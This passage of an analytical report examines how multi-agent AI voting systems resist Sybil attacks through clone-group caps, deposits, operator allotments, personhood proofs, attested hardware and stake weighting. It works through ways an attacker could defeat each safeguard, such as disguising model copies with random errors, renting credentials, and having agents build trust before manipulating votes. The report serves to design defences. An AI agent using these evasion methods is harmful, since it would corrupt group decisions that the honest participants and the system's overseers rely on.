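where *Q* is the quality of the agent's answer, *M* is the median quality and *R* measures the risk of manipulation. An answer that is 0.2 better than the median and carries no risk raises its agent's weight by 82 per cent. A blocked answer has a risk of at least 0.9 and incurs a further hundredfold reduction, so even an agent with an excellent record loses almost all its influence on that question.

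After each decision, MiniRep updates the agents' records. Its measure of an agent's recent quality moves 30 per cent of the way towards a worse result but only 8 per cent of the way towards a better one. If the manipulation checks flag an agent's answer, MiniRep also restricts that agent for at least three tasks. These rules are meant to catch agents that earn weight and then misuse it.

For a clone group of *m* agents, the combined weight cannot exceed

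*w* × (1 + 0.15(√*m* − 1))

where *w* is the largest individual weight in the group.

| Copies in the group | Maximum combined weight, relative to the strongest copy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.11 |
| 10 | 1.32 |
| 100 | 2.35 |
| 10,000 | 15.85 |

This cap slows the growth of a group's weight but does not stop it, so the rule still fails the splitting test. An operator would need 3,722 copies, instead of eleven without the cap, to outvote ten honest agents that run on ten other models and have the same individual weight.

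MiniRep's second safeguard is to limit which agents take part in the final vote. In the tests, it selected seven of ten. It tries to include at least three clone groups and no more than three agents from any one group. If all the selected agents had equal weights before the cap, three copies would hold about 22 per cent of the total, however many more their operator had registered. However, MiniRep relaxes these rules if it cannot otherwise fill all the places.

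### What the MiniRep tests found

Zhang and colleagues tested groups of ten agents, three of them malicious, on 100 tasks each in mathematics, Python programming and labelling the emotions in short texts. The agents ran on seven models, including Kimi, DeepSeek and versions of Qwen. Four mixes of models, four choices of malicious agents and seven attacks gave 112 attack conditions for each kind of task. The researchers applied every voting method to the same stored answers, and the agents did not debate.

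| Measure | Best alternative, no attack | MiniRep, no attack | Best alternative, under attack | MiniRep, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, accuracy | 59.25% | 66.75% | 54.37% | 61.95% |
| Programming, share of tasks solved | 79.50% | 77.75% | 77.92% | 78.15% |
| Emotions, all labels correct | 21.50% | 21.75% | 19.59% | 21.16% |
| Emotions, partial credit | 36.42% | 34.42% | 34.87% | 33.94% |

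MiniRep's clear gain was in mathematics. The best alternative there under attack was Beta reputation, and an equal-weight majority scored only 43.75 per cent. But MiniRep did slightly worse than Beta reputation in mathematics when the groups were made up of the weaker models. In programming, MiniRep was only 0.23 points ahead of EigenTrust under attack.

MiniRep led in mathematics by about 7.5 points both with and without an attack, so much of its lead probably came from judging answers better rather than from resisting sabotage. MiniRep used the small language model's verdicts before voting, while the other reputation methods received them only after each decision. MiniRep's combined manipulation check flagged only about 35 per cent of the malicious answers in mathematics and 10 per cent in programming.

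None of the tests measures the effect of the cap on clone groups separately. The appendices cover attacks that the checking models had not seen in training and compare different mixes of agents, but always with the complete system. In three of the four mixes, the largest clone group had three agents. It is therefore unclear how much the cap contributed, or how MiniRep would perform against thousands of copies.

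### Finding out which agents share a model

MiniRep depends on knowing which agents belong to which clone group. Zhang and colleagues consider this reasonable where a registry lists each agent's model or provider. But Reid and colleagues warn that one agent could register several times, and a registry that accepts whatever an operator declares cannot detect that a hundred supposedly different models are the same one. A company that hosts a model could confirm which agents use it, but an operator that runs a model on its own machines may be the only one who can see which model it is.

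A system could instead ask agents difficult questions and compare their wrong answers. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models. Such a close match suggests, but does not prove, a common origin.

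Some questions mislead almost every model, so a fair comparison of models' errors has to allow for common mistakes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) does this by checking how often other models choose the same wrong answer. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), which grouped 37 models by their shared errors, found a question on which all 37 chose the same "wrong" answer. It attributes such agreement partly to flaws in the test questions.

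Grouping participants by behaviour is an older idea. In federated learning, many participants train a shared model by sending it updates. FoolsGold, which Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh introduced in 2018, protects this process from fake participants. Fake participants with the same goal tend to send similar updates, while honest participants with different data send more varied updates. FoolsGold compares each participant's accumulated updates with the others' and reduces the influence of participants whose updates are similar.

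Identifying copies by their similarity works less well for votes, because honest agents also vote alike when they are right. Two independent agents that are each right 90 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions agree 82 per cent of the time. Comparing only their errors avoids this problem, but it requires questions with known answers, and accurate agents make few errors to compare.

An attacker can also make copies look different by adding mistakes. Suppose two copies always give the same answers to yes-or-no questions and are wrong 10 per cent of the time. If each independently reverses a random tenth of its answers, its error rate rises to 18 per cent, but the correlation between their errors falls from 1 to 0.39. Kohli measured the same average correlation among nine different models. The copies could make these extra mistakes on unimportant entries and vote together on the one their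 operator cares about.

An operator can also avoid the clone-group cap by running a different model for each agent. Kim and colleagues note that one public leaderboard alone lists more than 2,000 models. The cap therefore makes a deliberate attack only somewhat harder, though it does protect against honest mistakes that copies share.

### What the cap costs users of a popular model

Suppose six of ten agents belong to six separate companies that all use the same popular model, and the other four run on four different models. If each agent starts with a weight of 1, MiniRep's cap reduces the six agents' combined weight to 1.22, or about 0.20 each, and leaves the other four unchanged. The six companies' share of the vote falls from 60 per cent to 23 per cent.

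Whether treating copies as one voter improves decisions depends on how accurate the popular model is. Suppose six of ten agents are copies of that model and always agree, while the other four are independent and each right 70 per cent of the time. If all ten agents have equal votes, the six copies decide every outcome.

| Accuracy of the popular model | Group accuracy with equal votes | Group accuracy with the cap |
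|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 84% |
| 95% | 95% | 90% |

MiniRep would reduce the loss in the second row if its records gave the better model more weight. But no weighting can supply evidence the agents lack. In Kohli's tests, established methods that gave stable results closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the group's actual accuracy and what independent voters would have achieved. Hossain and colleagues trained a program to choose between majority voting and methods that allow for shared errors. On eight sets of factual questions, it chose majority voting every time.

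The cap is also harder to justify when a vote settles conflicting interests instead of a question of fact. If ten companies' agents vote on how to divide a shared computing budget, six of the agents may use the same model but represent companies with different interests. Treating those six as one voter would penalise their companies for choosing a popular model.

### Records that attach to a model version

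If copies make the same mistakes, evidence against one copy is also evidence against the others. If one version of a model regularly accepted retracted papers as sound, a system that kept a single record for that version could reduce the weight of every copy after the first few failures, instead of waiting for each to fail. An operator could not escape that record by giving the same model a new identity. Ethereum's larger fine for simultaneous offences also responds to shared faults, but only after each validator has offended.

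A shared record would also help honest newcomers. If a version has 450 good outcomes and 50 bad ones, the Beta formula gives it a score of 0.90, which is a better estimate for a new copy than the usual starting score of 0.5. But the outcomes have to come from different questions. If 100 copies with an error correlation of 0.65 judge the same entry, their answers provide only about as much information as 1.5 independent observations.

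How far a record carries over depends on what differs between the copies:

- **Prompts.** In *Social Chain of Thought*, giving copies of Qwen-2.5-32B different personas lowered their error correlation only from 0.69 to 0.65. But in *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), the correlation between a "skeptic" and an "advocate" on the same model ranged from 0.29 to 0.98 across six datasets. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) also found that different personas improved group results, and that combining them with different models helped most. A record from one role may therefore be a poor guide to another.
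- **Tools.** He and Yu list shared tools and sources among the possible causes of joint failure. Two copies with different search engines may still reason badly in the same way, but they will not necessarily read the same false page. Two different models with the same search engine might. A useful record would therefore have to say which tools an agent was using when it failed.
- **Fine-tuning.** Hossain and colleagues trained two copies of a Qwen model that differed only in the random seed used for training. Their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. A fine-tuned copy probably needs its own record, with the original's as a weak starting point.

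He and Yu are similarly cautious about their group tests, which they would repeat about every 30 days and immediately after any change to a model's version, tools or sources.

Deliberate sabotage usually comes from the operator's instructions rather than from the model. If every offence counted against the model version, an attacker could run misbehaving copies of a popular model to ruin the reputation of everyone who used it. A fairer system would count a mistake against the version only if it appeared among copies from several unrelated operators, and would count other misconduct against the operator responsible.

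A long shared record can also hide one bad copy. If a saboteur cast five bad votes and the system added them to the version's 500 earlier outcomes, the score would fall only from 0.90 to 0.89. The system could instead score each copy separately, counting the version's record as only ten outcomes, nine good and one bad, and adding the copy's own outcomes to those. A new copy would start at 0.83 and fall to 0.59 after five bad votes.

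But a starting score of 0.83 is dangerous if each copy can vote separately with that weight. An operator could download a model with a good record and register eleven copies, whose combined weight of 9.2 would outvote ten honest agents with 0.9 each. An inherited record is therefore safe only if it sets a single weight for the whole group of copies, which again requires identifying the agents in that group.

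## Tying voting power to something that cannot be copied

A system that cannot detect which agents are copies can still limit the copies' combined weight by tying votes to something scarce, such as money, a legal identity or a physical machine. Two platforms that attracted large numbers of AI agents in early 2026 required almost nothing scarce.

### What happens when identities are nearly free

ERC-8004 is a standard for public registries in which AI agents can find each other and read ratings before doing business. It launched on Ethereum in January 2026. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May. They counted 173,473 registered agents, but on each blockchain at most 15 per cent had a valid description file that listed a service.

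The registry does not let owners rate their own agents, but an owner can open a new blockchain account and rate them from there. Reviewers pay no deposit and do not have to show that they have used the agent. The median cost of a rating was 5.5 cents on Ethereum and about a quarter of a cent on Base. One extra top rating was enough to lift the median agent's average to 90 out of 100.

Because blockchains record every transfer, the researchers could trace each reviewer's wallet back to the account that first sent it money. They flagged reviewers as Sybils when several wallets traced back to the same account.

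| Blockchain | Ratings | Reviewers flagged | Ratings flagged | Rated agents with only flagged ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 3,058 | 73.5% | 41.4% | 15.8% |
| BNB Smart Chain | 29,444 | 59.2% | 96.3% | 77.9% |
| Base | 122,798 | 90.6% | 92.6% | 86.8% |

Shared funding does not prove common control, since an exchange can be the first to fund the wallets of many unrelated customers. But some groups clearly behaved as if they were automated. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with the same funder wrote about three quarters of all ratings. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets that each gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of those wallets did nothing else afterward.

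Ratings were most clearly inflated on Ethereum, among agents that offered a service. Flagged reviewers had rated 81 per cent of these agents. Among those that also had other ratings, removing the flagged ones lowered the median agent's score by 15.9 points. On BNB Smart Chain, removing flagged ratings raised the median score by 9.1 points, and on Base it made almost no difference. Many fake reviewers there may have been filling the registry with activity rather than promoting particular agents.

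Reviewers can attach proof that they paid the agent, but the registry does not check it. On Base, Xiong and colleagues flagged 92.6 per cent of ratings with a claimed payment and the same share of ratings without one. Language models also make fake identities easier to disguise. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) studies a single model that runs many seller accounts and words each fraudulent listing differently.

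Moltbook's figures of more than 1.5 million agents and about 17,000 human owners come from a database that the platform left exposed. According to *Hacking Moltbook*, a report on the database by the security company Wiz, anyone could register millions of agents with a simple loop. Moltbook did not check that an "agent" was software, so people could also post as agents. The database contained the keys to every account, including one with 502,223 points of "karma", Moltbook's reputation score. Until Moltbook fixed the fault, an attacker could have taken over a well-regarded agent instead of building a reputation.

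### Deposits

A deposit gives an operator something to lose. If the system never penalises honest agents, the earlier condition for deterring an operator becomes simpler. Misbehaving does not pay if the expected loss is greater than the gain:

*p* × *S* > *G*

Here *p* is the chance of detection, *S* is the deposit and *G* is the gain, which the operator keeps even if the system catches it. *ECO/CPO-DAG* (2026), a design for supply-chain records, notes that a smaller deposit is enough if detection also reverses the gain. The operator then keeps *G* only when it escapes detection, and the condition becomes *pS* > (1 − *p*)*G*. For a gain of $1,000, the deposit has to exceed these amounts:

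| Chance of detection | Offender keeps the gain | Detection reverses the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $1,111 | $111 |
| 50% | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| 10% | $10,000 | $9,000 |
| 1% | $100,000 | $99,000 |

*BE-CTDE* (2026), which applies deposits to agents that learn together, states the second condition as a minimum detection rate of *G*/(*S* + *G*). For example, if the deposit is $900 and the gain is $100, the system has to catch more than 10 per cent of offences.

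Mistaken penalties make deposits more expensive for honest operators. If the system catches 10 per cent of offenders but also takes the deposits of 1 per cent of honest agents, deterring a $1,000 gain requires a deposit of more than $11,111. An honest operator would then lose about $111 on average each time the system judged its agent.

Requiring a deposit for each vote makes it expensive to gain votes by copying an agent. Suppose ten honest agents each deposit $1,000 for one vote. An attacker would have to deposit $5,000 for five votes to hold a third of the total, or $11,000 for eleven votes to hold a majority. Suppose also that a majority can approve a fraudulent payment of $50,000, and that the attacker has a 50 per cent chance of being detected and losing the deposits but keeps the payment either way. The attacker's expected loss is then $5,500, far less than the payment. To deter the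 attack, the deposits for eleven votes would have to total more than $100,000, or about $9,100 each.

The calculation also assumes that detection does not depend on the attacker's votes. In *AgentCity*, several agents carry out the same task so that honest ones can expose a false result. Suppose three agents do so and each honest agent has an 80 per cent chance of noticing manipulation. If one agent is dishonest, the other two expose it 96 per cent of the time. If two are dishonest, they outvote the third and the chance of detection is zero, so no deposit is large enough to deter them. So the agents that decide on penalties cannot simply be the ones that might have to pay them.

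Stake shows that an operator has money, not that it is honest. In the ten-agent example, a careful student with $50 cannot vote, while a saboteur with $11,000 can control the result. The saboteur also gets the money back unless someone can prove that it voted dishonestly. At 6 per cent annual interest, locking up $11,000 for a month costs only $55, and an attacker without savings might be able to borrow the stake.

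Large deposits can also weaken an honest operator's reason to protect its reputation. Suppose an agent earns $10 a month and its operator borrows the deposit at 6 per cent a year. A $1,000 deposit leaves a profit of $5 a month, but a $2,000 deposit leaves nothing, so expulsion would no longer cost the operator any future profit. *Tempting the Agent* (2026), an economic model of markets where agents have no lasting identity, finds that a larger deposit can increase the temptation to cheat. Under the model's main assumptions, raising the deposit never makes cheating profitable overall if it was not already, but those assumptions exclude deposits so expensive that honest work loses money.

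Operators without savings could post other kinds of deposit. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests computing credits, a public certification record or payment held back until someone has checked the work. Holding back payment suits poorer operators best, because their agents earn the deposit as they work. A certification record works as a deposit only if its owner cannot get a clean one for free.

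### Fees and waiting periods

A registration fee is simpler than a deposit because nobody has to prove an offence. In the earlier example of ten honest agents, 181 newcomers with a weight of 0.05 each could win a majority, and a $10 fee would make this cost $1,810. A fee also makes whitewashing more expensive. But if a new identity can steal $50 before the group expels it, a $10 fee only reduces the thief's profit to $40.

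Honest newcomers pay the same fee, even if they need an identity only for a single small job. *Avoiding Whitewashing in Unstructured Peer-to-Peer Resource Sharing Network* (2013) points out that it is hard to set a price that deters whitewashers without also discouraging legitimate newcomers. It instead adjusts newcomers' starting reputation, lowering it when many participants leave with poor reputations, which is a sign of possible whitewashing. An attacker could abuse this by abandoning many identities with poor reputations at once, which would lower the starting reputation of every honest newcomer.

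A waiting period does little to stop an attacker because, as in Johnson's newcomer stage, a thousand copies can wait at the same time. Limiting how many identities can join each week prevents a sudden takeover, but an attacker can flood the queue. Suppose the system draws ten new members a week at random and an attacker submits 990 of the 1,000 applications. The attacker gets 9.9 of the ten places on average, and most honest applicants wait for years. The limit slows the attack but also keeps out honest agents whose votes could have diluted the attacker's.

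### One allotment of votes per operator

A system that knows who runs each agent can give every operator one vote to divide among its agents. Moltbook would have about 17,000 votes instead of 1.5 million, and an average operator's 88 agents would have 1/88 of a vote each. An operator who made another million copies would still have one vote. Penalties could also apply to the operator, so an expelled agent could not return under a new name. Xiong and colleagues recommend this kind of limit for ERC-8004, based on a verified identity or shared funding.

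*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes a formal model that separates people from the agents that act for them. Otherwise, it argues, an operator can escape a bad reputation by cloning agents or swapping an agent's model. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), agents carry digitally signed credentials as proof of their track record, and regulators could revoke offenders' credentials. When an agent joins a new group, the group could check these credentials instead of starting the agent's record from zero.

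How easily a group can identify operators depends on who governs the system. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems that one organisation governs, systems that several organisations share under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. A company can list its own agents, and partners can write the allotments into a contract. In an open environment, somebody has to verify strangers, and Reid and colleagues identify a gap in standards for agent identity.

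Shell companies are the obvious way around an operator limit. If forming one costs $100, an attacker who adds five to a group of ten operators gains a third of the votes for $500. Gaining a third in a group of 17,000 takes 8,500 companies and $850,000, so an operator limit protects large groups much better than small ones. The system could require companies to name their ultimate owners and give companies with the same owner one shared vote, but this works only if someone checks the answers. A shell company may also have no assets, so the system would still need a deposit to make a fine effective.

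One vote per operator can be unfair even when nobody cheats. A firm that runs agents for a thousand customers would get one vote, the same as a hobbyist with one agent. Like the cap on clone groups, this rule is harder to justify when agents are voting on how to divide money than when they are voting on a question of fact.

### Proof of being a distinct human

Companies can own other companies, but the ultimate owners are people. Proof of personhood gives each person one credential without necessarily revealing their name. World ID, for example, scans a person's iris and checks that it has not been registered before. Other projects hold gatherings at the same time in different places, since nobody can attend two at once. Douceur's conditions for resisting Sybil attacks without an authority include having participants test all identities simultaneously, which these gatherings do.

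*Toward Web 4.0* (2026) notes that proof of personhood doesn't transfer directly to AI agents, because they have no unique body and operators can duplicate them at almost no cost. An agent can still present its owner's credential, and the owner's vote stays the same size however many agents present it. Copying agents therefore adds no votes, but people who don't care about a vote may rent out their credentials. If an attacker added 8,500 rented credentials to a group of 17,000 people, at $20 each, the attacker would control a third of the votes for $170,000. The rented credentials would be genuine, so checking them again would not expose the attack.

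Proof of personhood shuts out people who live far from a scanner or a gathering, who refuse to give biometric data, or whom the scanner mistakes for someone else. Puzzles that people can solve at home would exclude fewer people, but AI models can now solve many tests designed to keep them out.

Cryptography can address part of the privacy problem. A credential can produce a different pseudonym for each voting system but always the same one within a system. This stops a banned person from rejoining a system under a new pseudonym and makes it hard for two systems to compare their members. But if the issuer replaces lost credentials with ones that produce new pseudonyms, a banned person can rejoin by claiming to have lost theirs. If it refuses to replace them, honest people who lose their credentials can no longer vote.

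Everyone must also trust the issuer. A dishonest issuer could add 8,500 invented people to the group of 17,000 and control a third of the votes without renting anything. Relying on several issuers reduces the power of each one, but a person could then collect a credential from every issuer unless the issuers compare records. A shared database is the easiest way to do that, but it brings back the central authority and much of the privacy risk. *Toward Web 4.0* raises the same problem for AI agents, where verified operators, deposits or model "fingerprints" might replace personhood but could concentrate trust in a single registrar.

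### Attested hardware

Some processors contain a secret key from the manufacturer and can use it to sign a statement about the software they are running. This is called remote attestation. It could show that an agent runs the model its operator declares, which would help a system identify clone groups. ERC-8004 allows for such evidence in a separate registry of independent checks, but Xiong and colleagues found no live version of that registry.

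Attestation does not by itself limit the number of agents. One genuine processor can run many copies, each with a valid statement, so the system would have to give each processor one vote and divide that vote among the agents running on it. An attacker would then need more processors to gain more votes. But if a processor that sells for $10,000 rents for $3 an hour, an attacker can rent a thousand of them for an hour for $3,000. For the cost of the hardware to matter, the system would have to require control of a processor for weeks or months.

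One vote per processor favours companies with large data centres and excludes operators that use a model through a commercial provider and control no processor. The system also depends on the manufacturer not issuing extra keys and on nobody extracting a key from a chip. An extracted key is data, so its holder could copy it and sign false statements that particular software is running.

### Stake-weighted judgement in Bittensor

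Bittensor is a blockchain network that pays participants for AI work and weights their judgements by stake. It is divided into markets called subnets, each for a particular task, where "miners" run AI models and "validators" score the results. For each miner, the network calculates the stake-weighted median score, the point with half of the stake on either side, and trims scores that deviate from it. Validators earn more when they stay close to the consensus.

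The design is meant to withstand dishonest validators with up to half of the stake. If three validators with 60, 30 and 10 units of stake give a miner scores of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9, the weighted median is 0.2, because the first validator holds more than half of the stake. The other two cannot correct the score even if they are right, and they may lose income for disagreeing.

Bittensor's stake was highly concentrated in early 2025. *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) studied 121,567 wallets across 64 subnets. In the median subnet, the richest 1 per cent of wallets held 90 per cent of the stake. That figure includes miners, who do not score anyone, but among validators alone the richest 1 per cent held 66 per cent. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1 per cent of wallets together held a majority of the stake.

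The number of independent decision-makers is uncertain. One person can own several wallets, which would make control more concentrated. But much of a validator's stake may belong to delegators who can move it elsewhere. Larger subnets and older ones were less concentrated.

A miner's stake was almost unrelated to the trust score validators gave it, so stake was a poor guide to the quality of a miner's work. Yet miners' rewards correlated more strongly with stake (0.5 to 0.8) than with trust (0.1 to 0.3). Validators with more stake agreed more closely with the consensus, but this is weak evidence that they judged well, because their stake helped determine the consensus.

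Lui and Sun propose capping the stake that counts for each wallet at the 88th percentile. In their Bittensor data, this would have increased the number of wallets needed for a majority. But the data come from a period when large holders had no reason to split their stakes, and under a cap they could keep their voting power by spreading their stakes across more wallets. The data also end the day before a major upgrade to Bittensor, so concentration may have changed since. Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, another decentralised AI project.

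### Robot swarms, where each voter needs a body

Copying a robot's software does not create another robot, so in a swarm that votes on what its sensors detect, each real voter costs as much as a robot. But one robot could send messages to the others under several names. The number of robots therefore limits the number of votes only if the system ties each identity to a separate robot or gives new identities no voting power.

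In *A Generic Framework for Byzantine-tolerant Consensus Achievement in Robot Swarms*, Zhao, Pacheco and colleagues use a scarce supply of digital tokens. To report an observation, such as the position of a food source, a robot deposits a third of its tokens. Once a proposal has enough deposits, the robots decide by token-weighted majority, so a false identity without tokens has no influence. The winners share the losers' deposits equally.

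Zhao and colleagues chose equal shares to stop rich robots from getting richer, but if robots can move tokens between identities, equal shares reward a robot for splitting its tokens among several of them. Suppose three winners share nine tokens, three each. If one winner had split its tokens among four identities, there would be six shares of 1.5 tokens, and it would collect six tokens instead of three. Splitting would not increase its vote at first, but its voting weight would grow faster than the others'.

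In *Swarm Oracle*, Pacheco, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested a similar system on 12 real robots that had to agree on the colour of a landmark. Each robot started with the same number of tokens. Up to four robots, a third of the swarm, gave false reports, refused to vote or blocked the others' view. The group never reached a wrong decision in these tests, but it took longer to decide when there were more attackers.

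The researchers then ran 400 longer simulations with four attackers each. In most, the attackers lost tokens, and the average time to agree fell from 6 minutes to 3.7 after about five decisions. In five simulations, however, the attackers ended up with more than 60 per cent of the tokens. They had started with exactly a third, so a single honest robot's mistake could let them win a decision, and each win gave them more weight in the next. Attackers that abstained lost influence only if the system created new tokens for the robots that voted, which works much like Ethereum's inactivity leak.

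Scarce tokens can prevent robots from inventing extra voters, but robots can still earn tokens honestly and then misuse them. In *Securing Federated Learning in Robot Swarms using Blockchain Technology* (2024), hostile robots first contributed good updates to a shared AI model and later used their tokens to manipulate it. When there were three or more hostile robots, they consistently gained more tokens than the honest ones.

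Swarms that accept new members need a further safeguard. *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) simulated 12 honest robots estimating how much of a floor was white. Two hostile robots joined at each of several set times, and two more joined whenever the swarm removed a robot. The swarm removed any robot that at least half of the voters listed as a suspect. Newcomers could vote on removals only after contributing either one or ten valid estimates.

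When robots needed one estimate to vote, hostile robots voted out honest ones and at times made up the entire swarm. When they needed ten, hostile robots reached 80 per cent of the swarm but later fell below a third. The honest robots could remove a hostile majority because most of its members could not yet vote. This recovery came in the last 15 minutes, when no new hostile robots were arriving, so the test does not show that the swarm could have withstood an endless supply of them.

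Requiring physical work is a stronger defense than a waiting period, since a robot can't measure the floor in ten places at once. But if it can send one measurement under ten names, all ten identities may qualify. Zakir and colleagues acknowledge that one vote per robot is still open to Sybil attacks if robots can create new identities. They rely on limiting how fast newcomers join, but in the takeover test each removal let in two more attackers.

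### Combining a record with a scarce resource

A system can set an operator's voting weight to *s* × *r*, where *s* is a scarce resource (the operator's deposit or allotment of votes) and *r* is a reputation score between 0 and 1. If the operator has to divide *s* among its agents, their combined weight can never exceed *s*, even if every copy has a perfect score. Adding the two numbers, as Delegated Proof of Reputation does, does not give this protection, because each copy with a positive score increases the operator's total weight.

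Suppose ten honest operators have deposited $100 each and have scores of 0.9. An attacker also deposits $100, and its agents start with a score of 0.5. This table gives the attacker's share of the vote under three rules:

| Voting weight | One identity | 100 copies | 100 copies after their scores fall to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit only | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Score only | 5.3% | 84.7% | 35.7% |
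| Deposit × score | 5.3% | 5.3% | 0.6% |

The deposit prevents the attacker from gaining weight by copying. The record lets the group take weight away after bad votes, even when the group cannot prove an offence serious enough to confiscate the deposit. But if the attacker can withdraw its money and register again, its score returns to 0.5 and its share to 5.3 per cent. The system can prevent this by recording the score against the operator, or slow it by holding deposits long after an agent leaves.

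Deposits must also stay with the identities that earned the scores. Otherwise, an operator could run a hundred agents with tiny deposits, wait until one had an excellent record and then move all the deposits to that agent. Selling identities creates the same problem. An ERC-8004 identity is a transferable token, so a buyer can acquire an agent together with its ratings.

Counting an agent's record as well as its deposit makes an attack slower but not necessarily more expensive. In the example, an attacker with new agents must deposit $900 to gain a third of the vote. If its agents first behave well until their scores also reach 0.9, it needs only $500, the same as if votes depended on deposits alone.
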